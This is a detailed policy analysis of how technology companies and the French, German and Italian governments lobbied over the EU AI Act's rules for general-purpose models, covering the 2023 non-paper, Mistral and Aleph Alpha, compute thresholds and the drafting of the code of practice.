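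It is harder to judge whether rising budgets influenced the omnibus. In *KI-Lobbying im transatlantischen Vergleich*, a policy paper from Germany's Friedrich Ebert Foundation, von Eynern and Schnock think the increase probably helped get industry demands into the proposal. But the political climate had already shifted. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, criticised the AI Act in a report on competitiveness that the Commission had requested. Less than two weeks later, Meta organised an open letter called "EU needs AI". The companies may therefore have spent more because they saw an opportunity. SOMO objects that lobbying had helped create that opportunity, since Draghi heard from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft but from only one consumer organisation.

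The campaign groups acknowledge that causes run in both directions. LobbyControl calls the growing access of business "both a cause, and a reflection, of the EU's agenda". It mainly argues that companies would not keep raising their lobbying budgets if the money achieved nothing. This is plausible, but a company might also spend more because its rivals do or because it faces more laws. Katzemich and colleagues make a better case, which does not depend on any one meeting. They argue that money pays for staff who can follow a law for years and know when to step in, and that private meetings give these staff confidential information and the trust of officials. Smaller organisations can't match that, even when officials are willing to hear them.

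In *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* (2026), Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl also tried to connect lobbying demands with results by comparing texts. Most of the comparisons concern data protection. On the proposal to loosen the limits on fully automated decisions, the groups concluded that the decisive lobbying seemed to have come mainly from insurers rather than technology companies, so the spending tables alone may not show who had the most influence on a proposal.

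## The French, German and Italian push against binding rules in 2023

In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for binding duties on every foundation model, the term then in use for general-purpose models. Five months later the governments of France, Germany and Italy proposed a code of conduct instead, with no penalties at first. Published letters, meeting records and the governments' own paper show the order of events quite well, but give much less evidence of why the governments took this position.

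### The open letter of June 2023

On 30 June, about two weeks after Parliament's vote, more than 150 executives sent an open letter to the EU institutions. The signatories were individuals, not 150 companies as Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) describes them. Some were professors or former office-holders, and several companies had more than one signatory. The heads of Siemens and Renault signed. *Over 150 top execs fear Europe will create a 'critical productivity gap'* (Shin, 2023) noted that the chief AI scientist of Meta, an American company, did too.

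In the English version, *Artificial Intelligence*, the signatories wrote that the draft law would "jeopardise Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty". They objected that Parliament wanted to regulate foundation models heavily "regardless of their use cases". The German version, *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2023), which includes the full list of signatories, warns that developers would face disproportionate compliance costs and liability, innovative companies would leave Europe, and investors would withdraw their money. The signatories gave no estimate of these costs.

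They did accept some regulation, saying that openness about how developers build models, labels on AI-generated content and safety tests before release all deserved consideration. But because so little was known about the real risks, they wanted the law to state only general principles, which a specialised EU body of experts would apply and update in dialogue with business.

According to Corporate Europe Observatory, former French digital minister Cédric O, Airbus chairman René Obermann and venture capital investor Jeannette zu Fürstenberg initiated the letter. O signed as a former secretary of state and named no company, although he had been a co-founder and shareholder of Mistral AI for about two months. Mistral's other three founders signed under the company's name. The chief executive of the health insurer Alan, who was "instrumental in forming" Mistral according to Fortune's *Mistral’s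 secret powerbroker keeps Europe’s AI hopes alive* (2025), also signed. At least five signatories had therefore helped to create Mistral, but the list links only three of them to the company. Nobody from Aleph Alpha signed.

### Mistral's access and Cédric O

Mistral started in April 2023 and had 22 employees when it began meeting senior officials. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that just over two months after the company started, its representatives discussed generative AI with Roberto Viola, who headed the Commission department responsible for the AI Act. President Emmanuel Macron invited Mistral and another French start-up, Dust, to dinner at the Élysée Palace. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, later wrote on Twitter that for the first time in his life he could "say something one week" and see the top of the French state announce something based on it the next.

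The campaign group takes this as a sign that the dinner influenced the French position on the AI Act. The post is evidence of access, but it is unclear from the words the group quotes which announcement Polu meant. It could have been about research funding or computing power. The government also appointed O and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, to an advisory committee on generative AI, which included people from Google, Meta and Renault.

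O advised Macron on the digital economy before becoming a minister, and he left the government in May 2022. He then worked for Mistral through his consulting company and advised it on public affairs until February 2024, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026), the record of a French parliamentary inquiry hearing. Corporate Europe Observatory writes that his shares had reportedly earned him €23 million.

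France's ethics authority for public office-holders, the HATVP, had limited what O could do after leaving office. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, it barred him from lobbying his former government colleagues and from owning shares in tech companies. The authority's later opinion on O's next venture, an education company, gives an example of such limits. *Délibération n° 2024-222 du 27 septembre 2024* (2024) told him not to lobby serving ministers who had been in government with him, or his own former staff in public posts, for three years after they stopped working together. It also put his former departments off limits until May 2025. Its ban on shareholdings covered only companies that he had supervised, or dealt with in certain other official ways, as a minister.

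That last condition would not have covered Mistral, which did not exist while O was in office. The 2024 conditions also do not mention the EU institutions or the president, who is not a member of the government under French law. If the authority worded its earlier limits the same way, O could have owned his shares and spoken to Macron and the Commission without breaking them. If Corporate Europe Observatory's broader summary is accurate, his shares are harder to reconcile with those limits.

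Electron Libre's *The HATVP is investigating a case against Cédric O* (2024) reported in June 2024 that the authority had confirmed opening a file on him. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 37* (2026) records that in February 2026 a member, Philippe Latombe, raised the case of an unnamed former digital minister who lobbied for a well-known French AI company. The authority's president, Jean Maïa, replied that the case raised the question of whether the authority could enforce its own conditions, and pointed to a new plan for checks. He did not say whether the former minister had broken any condition.

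O answered his critics under oath in May 2026, telling the inquiry that his positions had not changed "one iota" since he was a minister. Critics often quote a remark from 2022, when he said that Europe needed more regulation even if that made its rules differ from America's. O says that the Act as first proposed was balanced because it regulated uses, and that lawmakers later began to regulate the technology itself. He still supports strict rules for high-risk uses and told the inquiry that he regretted their delay, particularly for the rules protecting children, although the high-risk rules would burden his new company.

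O's position is coherent, but one of his dates is doubtful. He said that in September 2023 lawmakers introduced the provisions he objected to, but the letter he helped to organise had already attacked Parliament's rules for foundation models in June. He may have meant the compute threshold, which came later. He also told the inquiry that developers of models above the threshold must seek authorisation, whereas the Act requires them only to notify the Commission.

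### Aleph Alpha and the German government

Aleph Alpha, whose investors included SAP and Bosch, had similar access in Germany. Corporate Europe Observatory counts 12 meetings between the company and ministers or state secretaries from June to November 2023. Those it met included Chancellor Olaf Scholz, economy minister Robert Habeck and digital minister Volker Wissing. In August the company's founder, Jonas Andrulis, was a guest at the cabinet's retreat in Meseberg, where he met the whole government.

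The company joined the German lobby register on 17 August, according to the Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2023). That was about two months into the period for which Corporate Europe Observatory counted the meetings. German law did not require every company that met a minister to register, so the late entry does not prove a breach. The first entry gave no lobbying costs because no financial year had yet ended.

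LobbyControl obtained some of the papers that Aleph Alpha sent to the German government, in which the company argued that the law should regulate only the applications of AI models. The government adopted the same argument, and Corporate Europe Observatory presents this as a sign of influence. But larger companies had been making the argument since 2021, so German officials could have heard it from them. Aleph Alpha could add a German example of who might lose from the rules.

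### From near-agreement to a walk-out

Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023) reported that Mensch, speaking at a conference on 4 October, described Mistral's models as "middleware" and "almost as a programming language", which other people could use to write good software or malware. He thought the developers who built applications on a model should make those applications safe. In a November statement that Willison (2023) reproduces, he wrote, "We cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage."

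After the trilogue of 24 October, negotiators seemed close to agreeing on tiered rules for foundation models, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023). On 5 November the Spanish presidency of the Council circulated a draft that would require all providers of foundation models to document what their models could do and prove that they complied with copyright law. Providers of the most powerful models would also have to register them, assess systemic risks and undergo audits. Parliament had given up its plan for identical rules for every model, and the heaviest duties would fall mainly on companies outside Europe.

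French, German and Italian officials had met tech industry representatives in October to discuss industrial cooperation on AI. After the meeting, Habeck said, "We need an innovation-friendly regulation on AI, including general purpose AI." Corporate Europe Observatory said he "sounded like a tech spokesperson", but his statement was vague enough that a supporter of the Spanish draft could have made it. It does show that a senior German minister was linking the rules to industrial policy before the talks broke down.

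Taylor Wessing dates the break in negotiations to a meeting of the Council's telecommunications working party on 9 November, where France, Germany and Italy led opposition to any regulation of foundation models. The next day, Parliament's team walked out of the technical talks because the Spanish presidency had no clear mandate to negotiate, Table.Media reported. Kai Zenner, who was in the room as an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, later said the Act's chances at that moment were "maybe 0% or 10%", according to IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*.

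Under the Council's voting rules, four or more member states can block a law if they represent more than 35% of the EU's population. France, Germany and Italy have nearly half of that population, so they needed only one ally to block the AI Act.

### The non-paper of 18 November

France, Germany and Italy then set out their position in a two-page non-paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). It begins by welcoming the Commission's original proposal and the need for "comprehensive regulation". Its central claim is that the risks come from how people use AI systems, not from the underlying technology.

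The three governments distinguished between models and general-purpose AI systems, meaning products that people can put to specific uses, and said the law could regulate the systems. As an example, Meyer (2023) wrote in *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* that the rules could cover ChatGPT, the application, but not GPT-4, the model inside it.

For the models themselves the governments opposed "un-tested norms" and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". It would have worked like this:

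1. Every developer of a foundation model would have to publish a model card, a document describing what the model can do and where it fails. The card might list the number of parameters, the intended uses, the results of studies on bias and the results of security tests.
2. Developers' own best practice would determine the details, and the codes could follow principles that the G7 countries had just agreed.
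3. An AI governance body could write guidelines and check the cards. Companies could report breaches to it, and it should make suspected violations public.
4. There would be no sanctions at first. If developers repeatedly broke the transparency rules and failed to correct this, the EU could create penalties after an observation period and an impact assessment.

The case for this approach was reasonable in November 2023. Few people outside the developers knew how to test a large model, and no EU body had done it. Lawmakers might have written requirements that were useless two years later, and a statute is slow to change. The governments also worried that extra administration would make it harder for new European firms to compete with companies already far ahead. A trial period would have given regulators some experience before they wrote penalties.

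The word "mandatory" was the most contentious part of the plan. In the Verfassungsblog essay *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023), Jascha Bareis asked how a rule could be mandatory without enforcement or sanctions, and described the plan as lofty principles with "no external check". This slightly overstates the problem, since the governance body could have checked the model cards and exposed offenders. But it could not have fined anyone, and a developer that ignored the code could expect years of observation, assessment and new legislation before facing a fine. Bareis also argued that the plan would shift costs from a few large developers to the thousands of smaller firms and public agencies that use their models.

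The non-paper also differs from the Spanish draft in that it does not mention copyright, which mattered a great deal to authors and publishers who wanted to know what developers had trained their models on. The governments also rejected a "two-tier approach", although few European companies were likely to reach the upper tier soon. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, only GPT-4 met the threshold in the eventual deal. A government that only wanted to protect its own start-ups could have accepted strict rules for the biggest models and asked for light rules for the rest. But Mistral and Aleph Alpha hoped to build much larger models, and according to Taylor Wessing, they argued that tiers amounted to a "regulation within regulation".

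### The replies and the December talks

Parliament's negotiators rejected the plan. Voss, a conservative, wrote that they "cannot accept" it and that even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information duties, which Parliament was already asking for. A few days earlier, Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, had considered resolving the dispute by removing foundation models from the text and leaving them to a future AI body and implementing acts, but he told reporters that this was "not the desired scenario", according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*.

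A group of AI experts wrote to the German government on 28 November. Bareis quotes their warning that without coverage of foundation models "a weakened or failed AI Act would be regarded as a historic failure". Agnès Callamard, Amnesty International's secretary general, responded in the organisation's statement *EU*, which accused the three countries of putting the law at risk. The Mozilla Foundation's *The AI Act foundation models from gridlock to go ahead* argued more mildly that a middle ground was available to all sides. Opponents of the non-paper also cited President Biden's executive order of 30 October, which required developers of powerful models to report their safety tests to the US government. The order made it harder to argue that Europe would be alone in imposing binding duties.

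The Commission offered a compromise on 19 November, the day after the non-paper. Taylor Wessing describes it as a softer version of the tiers. All providers would publish model cards, models with systemic risk would face extra monitoring, and a code of practice would help companies comply. The text did not mention sanctions. The compromise became the new basis for the talks, but negotiators made no progress on foundation models at a meeting on 27 November, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*. The member states' ambassadors returned to the question on 1 December.

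The final trilogue opened on 6 December. IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations* reported that, by the last hours of the first long session, negotiators were in "strong disagreement" over police use of AI and France was leading a demand for a broad exemption for military and defence uses. The deal they reached on the night of 8 December still placed binding duties on models, so the three governments had failed to keep models out of the law, but the requirements were lighter than Parliament's original ones. Both start-ups seemed content. Mensch called the Act "perfectly manageable for us", and Andrulis credited "a lot of work" for improvements "on the finish line".

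### Microsoft's deal with Mistral

In February 2024, before Parliament had formally approved the Act, Microsoft and Mistral announced a partnership. Microsoft would invest €15 million and offer Mistral's models to its customers, and Mistral would use Microsoft's computing power. The investment was much smaller than the $13 billion that Jacobin's *Why Is Europe So Far Behind Silicon Valley?* says Microsoft had invested in OpenAI. But it tied Mistral to a large American company, after Mistral and its supporters had argued for lighter rules so that Europe could have AI companies of its own. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told Jacobin that such deals let big tech companies "co-opt or neutralize" possible rivals.

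The journalist Luca Bertuzzi asked whether Microsoft's deal with Mistral had been in preparation during the negotiations. He reported that people involved in the talks had noticed Microsoft, Google and others lobbying less towards the end. In this account, Mistral did their "dirty work". Green members of Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had acted as a front for Microsoft, in breach of lobbying rules.

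Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that the talks with Mistral took "some months of work", and Bertuzzi (2024), in *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act*, concluded that Mistral had been negotiating with Microsoft while it lobbied "fiercely" for softer rules. Officials who heard Mistral's case for European independence would have wanted to know this. Smith's remark is evidence only that the talks and the lobbying overlapped, not that Microsoft directed the lobbying or paid for it.

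The companies' stated positions also don't fit well with the theory that Microsoft was using Mistral. In October 2023, Microsoft had asked governments to regulate only the most capable models, which meant accepting a tier for them. Mistral opposed any rules on models themselves, contrary to Microsoft's written request, and the non-paper rejected tiers. Microsoft may have been happy with either result. Mistral had strong reasons of its own to oppose the rules, and Mensch had been stating them publicly since early October.

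The Commission also said it would look into the partnership under competition law. A merger or competition inquiry is about whether a deal harms the market, so it would not settle who lobbied for whom. No inquiry has publicly found that Mistral acted for Microsoft.

### Lobbying, industrial policy and caution

Taylor Wessing and Bareis wrote at the time that the governments had acted under pressure from their national AI companies. The order of events supports this. France, Germany and Italy had taken part in the Council's work for months, and an agreement on tiers was close in late October. They turned against it after a summer and autumn in which Mistral and Aleph Alpha had unusual access. France had also drafted the Council's first rules for general-purpose systems in 2022, when no French company had much to lose.

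The governments also had their own reasons. In April 2023, two months before the first of Aleph Alpha's 12 meetings, an internal memo in the German economy ministry (BMWK) recommended "making the BMWK visible" on AI because the subject was getting so much press. A ministry that wanted credit for a German AI success needed little persuading to meet Aleph Alpha. Meyer thought Germany's enthusiasm for the company and O's closeness to Macron were more likely motives than any wish to please American firms. France kept to this course after O had stopped advising Mistral. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Macron announced $113 billion of investment in AI and called for simpler rules, according to GZERO Media's *France puts the AI in laissez-faire*.

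The governments said they doubted the wisdom of regulating a young technology, and such doubts predated Mistral. In December 2022 the Council had already put off the details of its rules for general-purpose systems. The French draft of 2022 had concerned systems that might end up in high-risk uses, so France could say in 2023 that it still wanted to regulate uses. France was also sceptical of the danger. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, notes that it signed international declarations about grave risks from AI while playing those risks down. But these doubts alone don't explain why the three governments hardened their position so late, or why they dwelt on "European players" in a global race in their non-paper.

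Italy's position is harder to explain by lobbying, because neither start-up was Italian and the campaign groups' accounts name no Italian developer with comparable access. The Italian government may have cared more about industrial cooperation with France and Germany than about any one company.

The start-ups were most likely lobbying governments that already leaned their way. These governments wanted national AI companies and had never been keen on detailed rules for models. Mistral and Aleph Alpha, as the companies supposedly at risk, could tell them at a crucial moment that this particular draft would do damage. That probably affected how hard and how late the governments fought. Whether they would have opposed the draft without the two companies is unknown, and the internal French and Italian papers that might settle the question are not public.

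### Mistral and Aleph Alpha since 2023

Mistral raised money at a valuation of €11.7 billion and in May 2026 presented agreements with BMW, Airbus and the energy company EDF, though ActuIA's *EDF, BMW, Airbus* (2026) noted that the partners had published few financial details. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that Mensch said in March 2025 that the AI Act was premature but "in a workable state", and that Europe had bigger problems. Mistral signed both the code of practice and a call to delay the Act that year. At O's hearing in 2026, the inquiry's rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, remarked that the law had not stopped Mistral from growing. O replied that Mistral had raised hundreds of millions before the law existed, and that the better question was whether anyone could have started the company afterwards.

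By July 2025, Aleph Alpha had moved from developing frontier models to providing AI services for businesses, including adapting other companies' models, according to Bertuzzi (2025), *Germany's Aleph Alpha to join EU code of practice for AI models*. It signed the code's chapters on transparency and copyright but not the one on systemic risk, which was no longer relevant to it. A merger with the Canadian developer Cohere was pending in April 2026, according to *Aleph Alpha*, a page in Europe Alternatives' directory of European software. In July 2026, the company was still asking the German government to apply the AI Act with little bureaucracy and to protect providers based in Germany, according to *praxisnahe und bürokratiearme Umsetzung der Europäischen Datenschutzgrundverordnung* (2026), an entry in the Bundestag's lobby register.

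## What the final law kept and dropped

In a non-paper of November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed a code of conduct instead of binding rules for developers of general-purpose models. The final Act imposed binding rules anyway, as the European Parliament had proposed in June 2023, but it dropped much of what Parliament wanted for all but the largest models.

### Parliament's Article 28b

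Parliament put its duties for foundation model providers in a new Article 28b, available on EUR-Lex, the EU's official law database. Providers had to meet them before releasing a model, whether they sold it on its own, built it into a product or gave it away under an open-source licence.

The provider had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and document those that remained. It had to check its data sources for bias, test the model thoroughly during development, and reduce energy use once standards existed. It also had to write instructions for companies building on the model, run a quality management system and register the model in an EU database. Providers of generative models had further duties, including building in safeguards against illegal content and publishing a summary of the copyrighted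 material in their training data.

A university group with a small open model would have faced the same obligations as OpenAI, which was a good reason to divide models into tiers, whoever proposed it.

### The three texts compared

The fines in the table below come from *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act* (Bommasani, Hau and colleagues, 2024), a Stanford study that coded the requirements in the Act and two earlier proposals. The other entries come mainly from the Act and the proposals themselves.

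| | Parliament, June 2023 | Non-paper, November 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | All foundation models, same duties | All foundation models, no tiers | All general-purpose models, with extra duties for systemic risk |
| Risk assessment | Every provider | No duty; model cards describe limits | Only providers of models with systemic risk |
| Independent evaluation | An example of a suitable method | No duty; cards may report security tests | No express duty to use outsiders; the Commission can appoint experts |
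| Copyright and training data | Public summary of copyrighted data, for generative models | Not mentioned | Copyright policy and public summary of all training content, for every model |
| Energy | Reduce use and make consumption measurable | Not mentioned | Part of the technical documentation |
| Open source | No exemption | No exemption mentioned | Exempt from two documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk |
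| Maximum fine | 2% of worldwide turnover or €10 million | None at first | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
| Role of codes | None; standards and benchmarks guide compliance | Take the place of binding duties | An optional way to show compliance |

### Where Parliament lost

Parliament's biggest loss was the general duty to assess and reduce risks. Under Parliament's Article 28b, the developer of a mid-sized model that writes less favourably about some ethnic groups would have had to look for that bias and deal with it. Article 53 of the final Act requires the developer to document how it trained and tested the model, but not to correct the bias. A small company that builds a CV-sorting tool on the model then has to find the bias itself.

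Developers of the most capable models must still assess risks, but only systemic ones. The Act's definition of systemic risk, in the copy maintained by the Future of Life Institute, covers harm that can spread at scale and affects public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It does not mention the environment or democracy, although a threat to democracy could presumably count as harm to society.

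In Article 28b, Parliament named the involvement of independent experts only as an example of an appropriate method, so a provider might have complied in another way. Microsoft still wanted the reference removed. The final wording, reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024), does not require outsiders to carry out the evaluations. The Commission can bring in outsiders itself under rules that took effect on 10 August 2026, which appear in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Parliament had wanted developers to consider outside testing as a normal part of building a model, but the Act largely leaves it to the regulator to request it.

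The public also gets less information than Parliament intended. Bommasani and colleagues counted 25 requirements for general-purpose models in the Act and found that most are disclosures to governments or to companies that build on the models. Developers must publish only one of these disclosures, the training-data summary. For providers outside the top tier, the only duty beyond disclosure is to have a copyright policy.

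Parliament wanted developers to use less energy, but the Act only requires them to document how much they use. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, companies that sign the code record compute and energy use on a standard form, which they must show to the AI Office on request and may publish. Open-source developers outside the top tier don't have to complete the form. The final rules for these models omit Parliament's requirements for a quality management system and registration in the EU database.

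Copyright is the main exception. Microsoft, Google and Meta had opposed the disclosure duty, yet the Act extended it from generative models to all general-purpose models and added the requirement for a copyright policy. But rights holders lost the requirement that the summary deal specifically with copyrighted works. A novelist might learn from a summary of all training content that a developer used large collections of books, but not which books were still in copyright.

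### Where the three governments lost

France, Germany and Italy had opposed both binding rules for models and a two-tier system, and the Act contains both. According to The Decoder, one of their objections to tiers was that if a code bound only the largest providers, most of them American, customers might trust smaller European providers less and buy elsewhere. The maximum fine is higher than the one Parliament had proposed.

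The Act's code of practice has a different legal role from the code of conduct in the governments' non-paper. The non-paper proposed no other rules for foundation models, whereas a developer that refuses to sign the Act's code still has legal duties under the Act.

The non-paper would have given the public more information than the Act does in one respect. It would have required developers to make a model card available for every model, whereas under the Act they must give similar information only to authorities and to companies that build on the model. But developers' own practice would have determined what the cards contained, so the comparison is not entirely fair to the Act.

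### How far companies were from Parliament's draft

*Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023), published the day after Parliament voted, assessed ten major developers. The researchers found 22 requirements for foundation models in Parliament's text and selected the 12 they could check from public information. They scored each developer's leading model from 0 to 4 on each requirement, for a maximum of 48. Two of the researchers scored all the models separately and agreed fairly well (a Cohen's kappa of 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The whole team then settled the differences.

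No developer came close to full marks. BLOOM, an open model from Hugging Face and the BigScience project, scored highest with 36, according to Tech Brew (2023). Google's PaLM 2 scored 27, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 25 and Meta's LLaMA scored 21. Anthropic, AI21 Labs and Aleph Alpha each scored less than a quarter of the available points. Aleph Alpha's low score gave it a practical reason, largely unrelated to European sovereignty, to oppose the draft.

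Most developers did badly on copyrighted data, energy use, risk mitigation and evaluation. Later that year, large companies were lobbying against the duties on copyrighted data and energy use, which would have required them to change their practices. The study can't show whether those changes were reasonable. A low score may mean a company was secretive, or that lawmakers had asked for something nobody yet knew how to do. The researchers thought both problems existed, since standards for evaluating models were unfinished but many companies could easily have disclosed more.

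The researchers concluded that compliance was feasible, partly because a developer that matched the better of OpenAI and Hugging Face on each requirement would score 42. But it would be hard for one company to match both. The study found that open developers did well on disclosing data and compute, while closed ones did well on monitoring how people used their models. Once a company has released a model's weights, it has little control over how people use them. Still, the researchers expected many developers to reach the high 30s or more with plausible changes.

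The scores also leave out some of the hardest duties, which outsiders could not check, so they probably understate how far companies were from complying with the whole article. The researchers wrote the scoring rules themselves and did not present them as a legal interpretation. They spent the following months discussing the Act with EU legislators and published a compromise proposal in December, so they were not entirely neutral observers of the negotiations.

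### Verdicts on the December deal

The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory called the result "a major victory" for the big technology companies and wrote that "only a set of transparency rules" remained of Parliament's obligations. That is nearly accurate for most models but wrong for the top tier, where the duties go well beyond transparency. The group did mention higher obligations for these models, but thought they would apply to almost nobody.

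Press coverage was also critical. The Information ran the headline "Europe's AI Act Has Landed With Fewer Teeth Than Originally Proposed" and reported that lawmakers had given in to France, Germany and Italy and added exemptions for open-source models. The headline is fair if "originally" means Parliament's draft, but not if it means the Commission's 2021 proposal.

Legal and academic observers were more impressed that binding rules existed at all. Smuha called the Act a landmark in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*, contrasting it with the ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations that made up most other AI regulation. Bommasani and colleagues called it a watershed, but regretted that it gave independent researchers no access to models and users no way to report harm.

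Arthur Mensch called the Act "perfectly manageable", which suggests that it burdens Mistral less than the company had feared, but his comment is weak evidence of whether the law protects anyone. He also had customers and investors to reassure. He still objected to some of the Act's possible demands, saying in an interview that it should not force Mistral to disclose business secrets.

### How many models cross the threshold

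In March 2024, Corporate Europe Observatory claimed that only GPT-4 crossed the compute threshold of 10^25 operations. Later estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training, suggest that this was already out of date. Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra had used about five times that amount, and Mistral Large, released that February, was just above the threshold. Developers often don't publish these figures, so the campaign group could easily have missed them.

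By August 2024, when the Act entered into force, Bommasani and colleagues listed eight models from seven developers. Epoch AI's list, which runs to mid-2025, has 33 models from about a dozen developers, and Mistral is the only European company on it. Another 22 models might have crossed the threshold. Many of the estimates are rough, and those that Epoch AI inferred from benchmark scores can easily be wrong by a factor of two. Some models on the list are not on the EU market.

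The number is almost certainly much higher now. In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 operations, ten times the legal threshold, by the start of 2027. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, on the Centre for the Governance of AI's website, forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the legal threshold by the end of 2028.

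The argument that the top tier is practically empty no longer holds. Because the threshold is fixed and developers keep using more compute, the strictest duties now apply to more companies without any change in the law. But Parliament wanted risk duties for every foundation model, and most models still have none. Epoch AI counted at least 324 models that had probably used more than 10^23 operations by spring 2025, roughly the level at which the Commission's guidelines begin to treat a model as general-purpose. Its list for the top tier had only about a tenth as many.

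The growing number of models also gives companies an argument for raising the threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a recommendation to move it to 10^26. Only two models on Epoch AI's list, Claude Opus 4 and Grok-3, have estimates above that level, although several others have no numerical estimate. A higher threshold could spare regulators from supervising models that are no longer exceptional, but it would also free the developers of those models from the duty to assess systemic risks.

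A compute threshold can also miss models that are dangerous for other reasons. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could place ESM3, a protein-design model, in the top tier even though it was trained with only a tenth of the threshold compute. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025), by contrast, reads the law as requiring proof of systemic risk as well as high capabilities, which would give companies more room to contest being placed in that tier.

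### Why a match does not prove influence

Google and Microsoft asked governments in September and October 2023 to regulate only the most capable models, and the Act reserves its risk duties for those models. The companies were not the only source of this idea. *Compromise Proposal on GPAI* (2023), a draft that circulated during Parliament's negotiations in April 2023, already defined "large training runs" as those needing computing resources above "a very high threshold". The Stanford researchers suggested in June that only the most influential providers might have to disclose how people use their models, as with similar duties for online platforms.

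The non-paper can't explain the tiers either, since it opposed them and came after the Spanish presidency had proposed them. Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023) describes a Spanish proposal of 7 November that already set special testing requirements for "high-impact" models. Pressure from the three governments may have helped lighten the duties in each tier, but the existence of the tiers is poor evidence that it did.

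Companies also asked for so much that some of their requests were likely to match the final law by chance. Meta alone proposed changes to dozens of articles. A fair test of influence would also count the requests that failed, such as Google's opposition to a compute threshold and the companies' objections to disclosing training data, and would apply the same standard to everyone else who made suggestions. If similarity were enough to prove influence, Stanford researchers could claim as much credit for the Act as the companies. Their compromise proposal of December 2023 had two tiers, and its training-data summary, like the Act's, left out any specific reference to copyright.

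## How the code of practice changed from draft to draft

The code of practice spells out how developers can meet the Act's duties. Independent experts wrote it between September 2024 and July 2025, publishing three drafts before the final text and explaining many of their changes. Anyone can therefore compare the wording before and after a round of lobbying, which is impossible for the closed trilogues of 2023.

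### Thirteen experts and a thousand participants

The AI Office appointed 13 experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups: one on transparency and copyright, one on assessing systemic risks, one on technical measures to reduce those risks, and one on governance within companies. The experts included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake, and Rishi Bommasani, who had co-written the Stanford studies of Parliament's draft and the final Act. The AI Office chose them for their expertise and independence, including the absence of financial interests in the matter.

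Work on the code began on 30 September 2024 with a plenary meeting of nearly 1,000 participants, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The companies that would have to follow the code had the first of several workshops of their own on 23 October. The first draft appeared on 14 November. Participants sent 354 written submissions on it and 336 on the second draft, according to the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025).

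The third draft, expected in mid-February 2025, came out on 11 March, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission finally publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Act set a deadline of 2 May for the final code, but the Commission published it on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties for general-purpose models began. COMMUNIA, an association that campaigns for the public domain and users' rights, attributes the delay to pushback against the code from several stakeholders.

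The chairs added notes to the second and third drafts on what they had changed and why. They usually attributed objections to "providers" or "stakeholders" and named no company. Even so, the notes are closer to an official record of why wording changed than anything public from the 2023 negotiations.

| | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, comments until January 2025 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final code, July 2025 |
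|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal discrimination | A systemic risk | A systemic risk | For "potential consideration" | Not a specified risk, but signatories must look for other systemic risks |
| Training data from third parties | "Reasonable copyright due diligence" | Due diligence, assurances from the supplier and, if necessary, random samples | "Reasonable efforts" to learn whether crawlers obeyed opt-outs | No commitment |
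| Outside evaluation before release | Independent expert assessments | Only in two situations | The rule, with exceptions | The rule, with exceptions |
| Publication of safety documents | "Appropriate public transparency" | Always, with redactions | Where necessary to assess and mitigate risk | Same condition, and summaries are enough |

### Illegal discrimination

The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) would have required signatories with models in the top tier to treat five risks as systemic: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale manipulation; loss of human oversight; and "large-scale, illegal discrimination". The chairs were concerned that a biased model could pass its bias on to many products. For example, if a model marks down CVs with foreign names, hundreds of CV-sorting tools built on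 it may do the same.

A separate list contained risks that signatories only had to consider, such as privacy violations. Google and Microsoft used identical wording to ask for discrimination to be moved to that list, according to *Coded for Privileged Access*, an April 2025 study by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl. The study draws on interviews and confidential papers the companies had sent to national governments. In the third draft, the chairs moved discrimination to an appendix of "other types of risks for potential consideration".

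The two campaign groups conclude that Google and Microsoft coordinated their positions down to minute details. That is likely, although both companies could have copied the identical passage from a trade association. Either way, the shared wording does not show that their papers persuaded the chairs.

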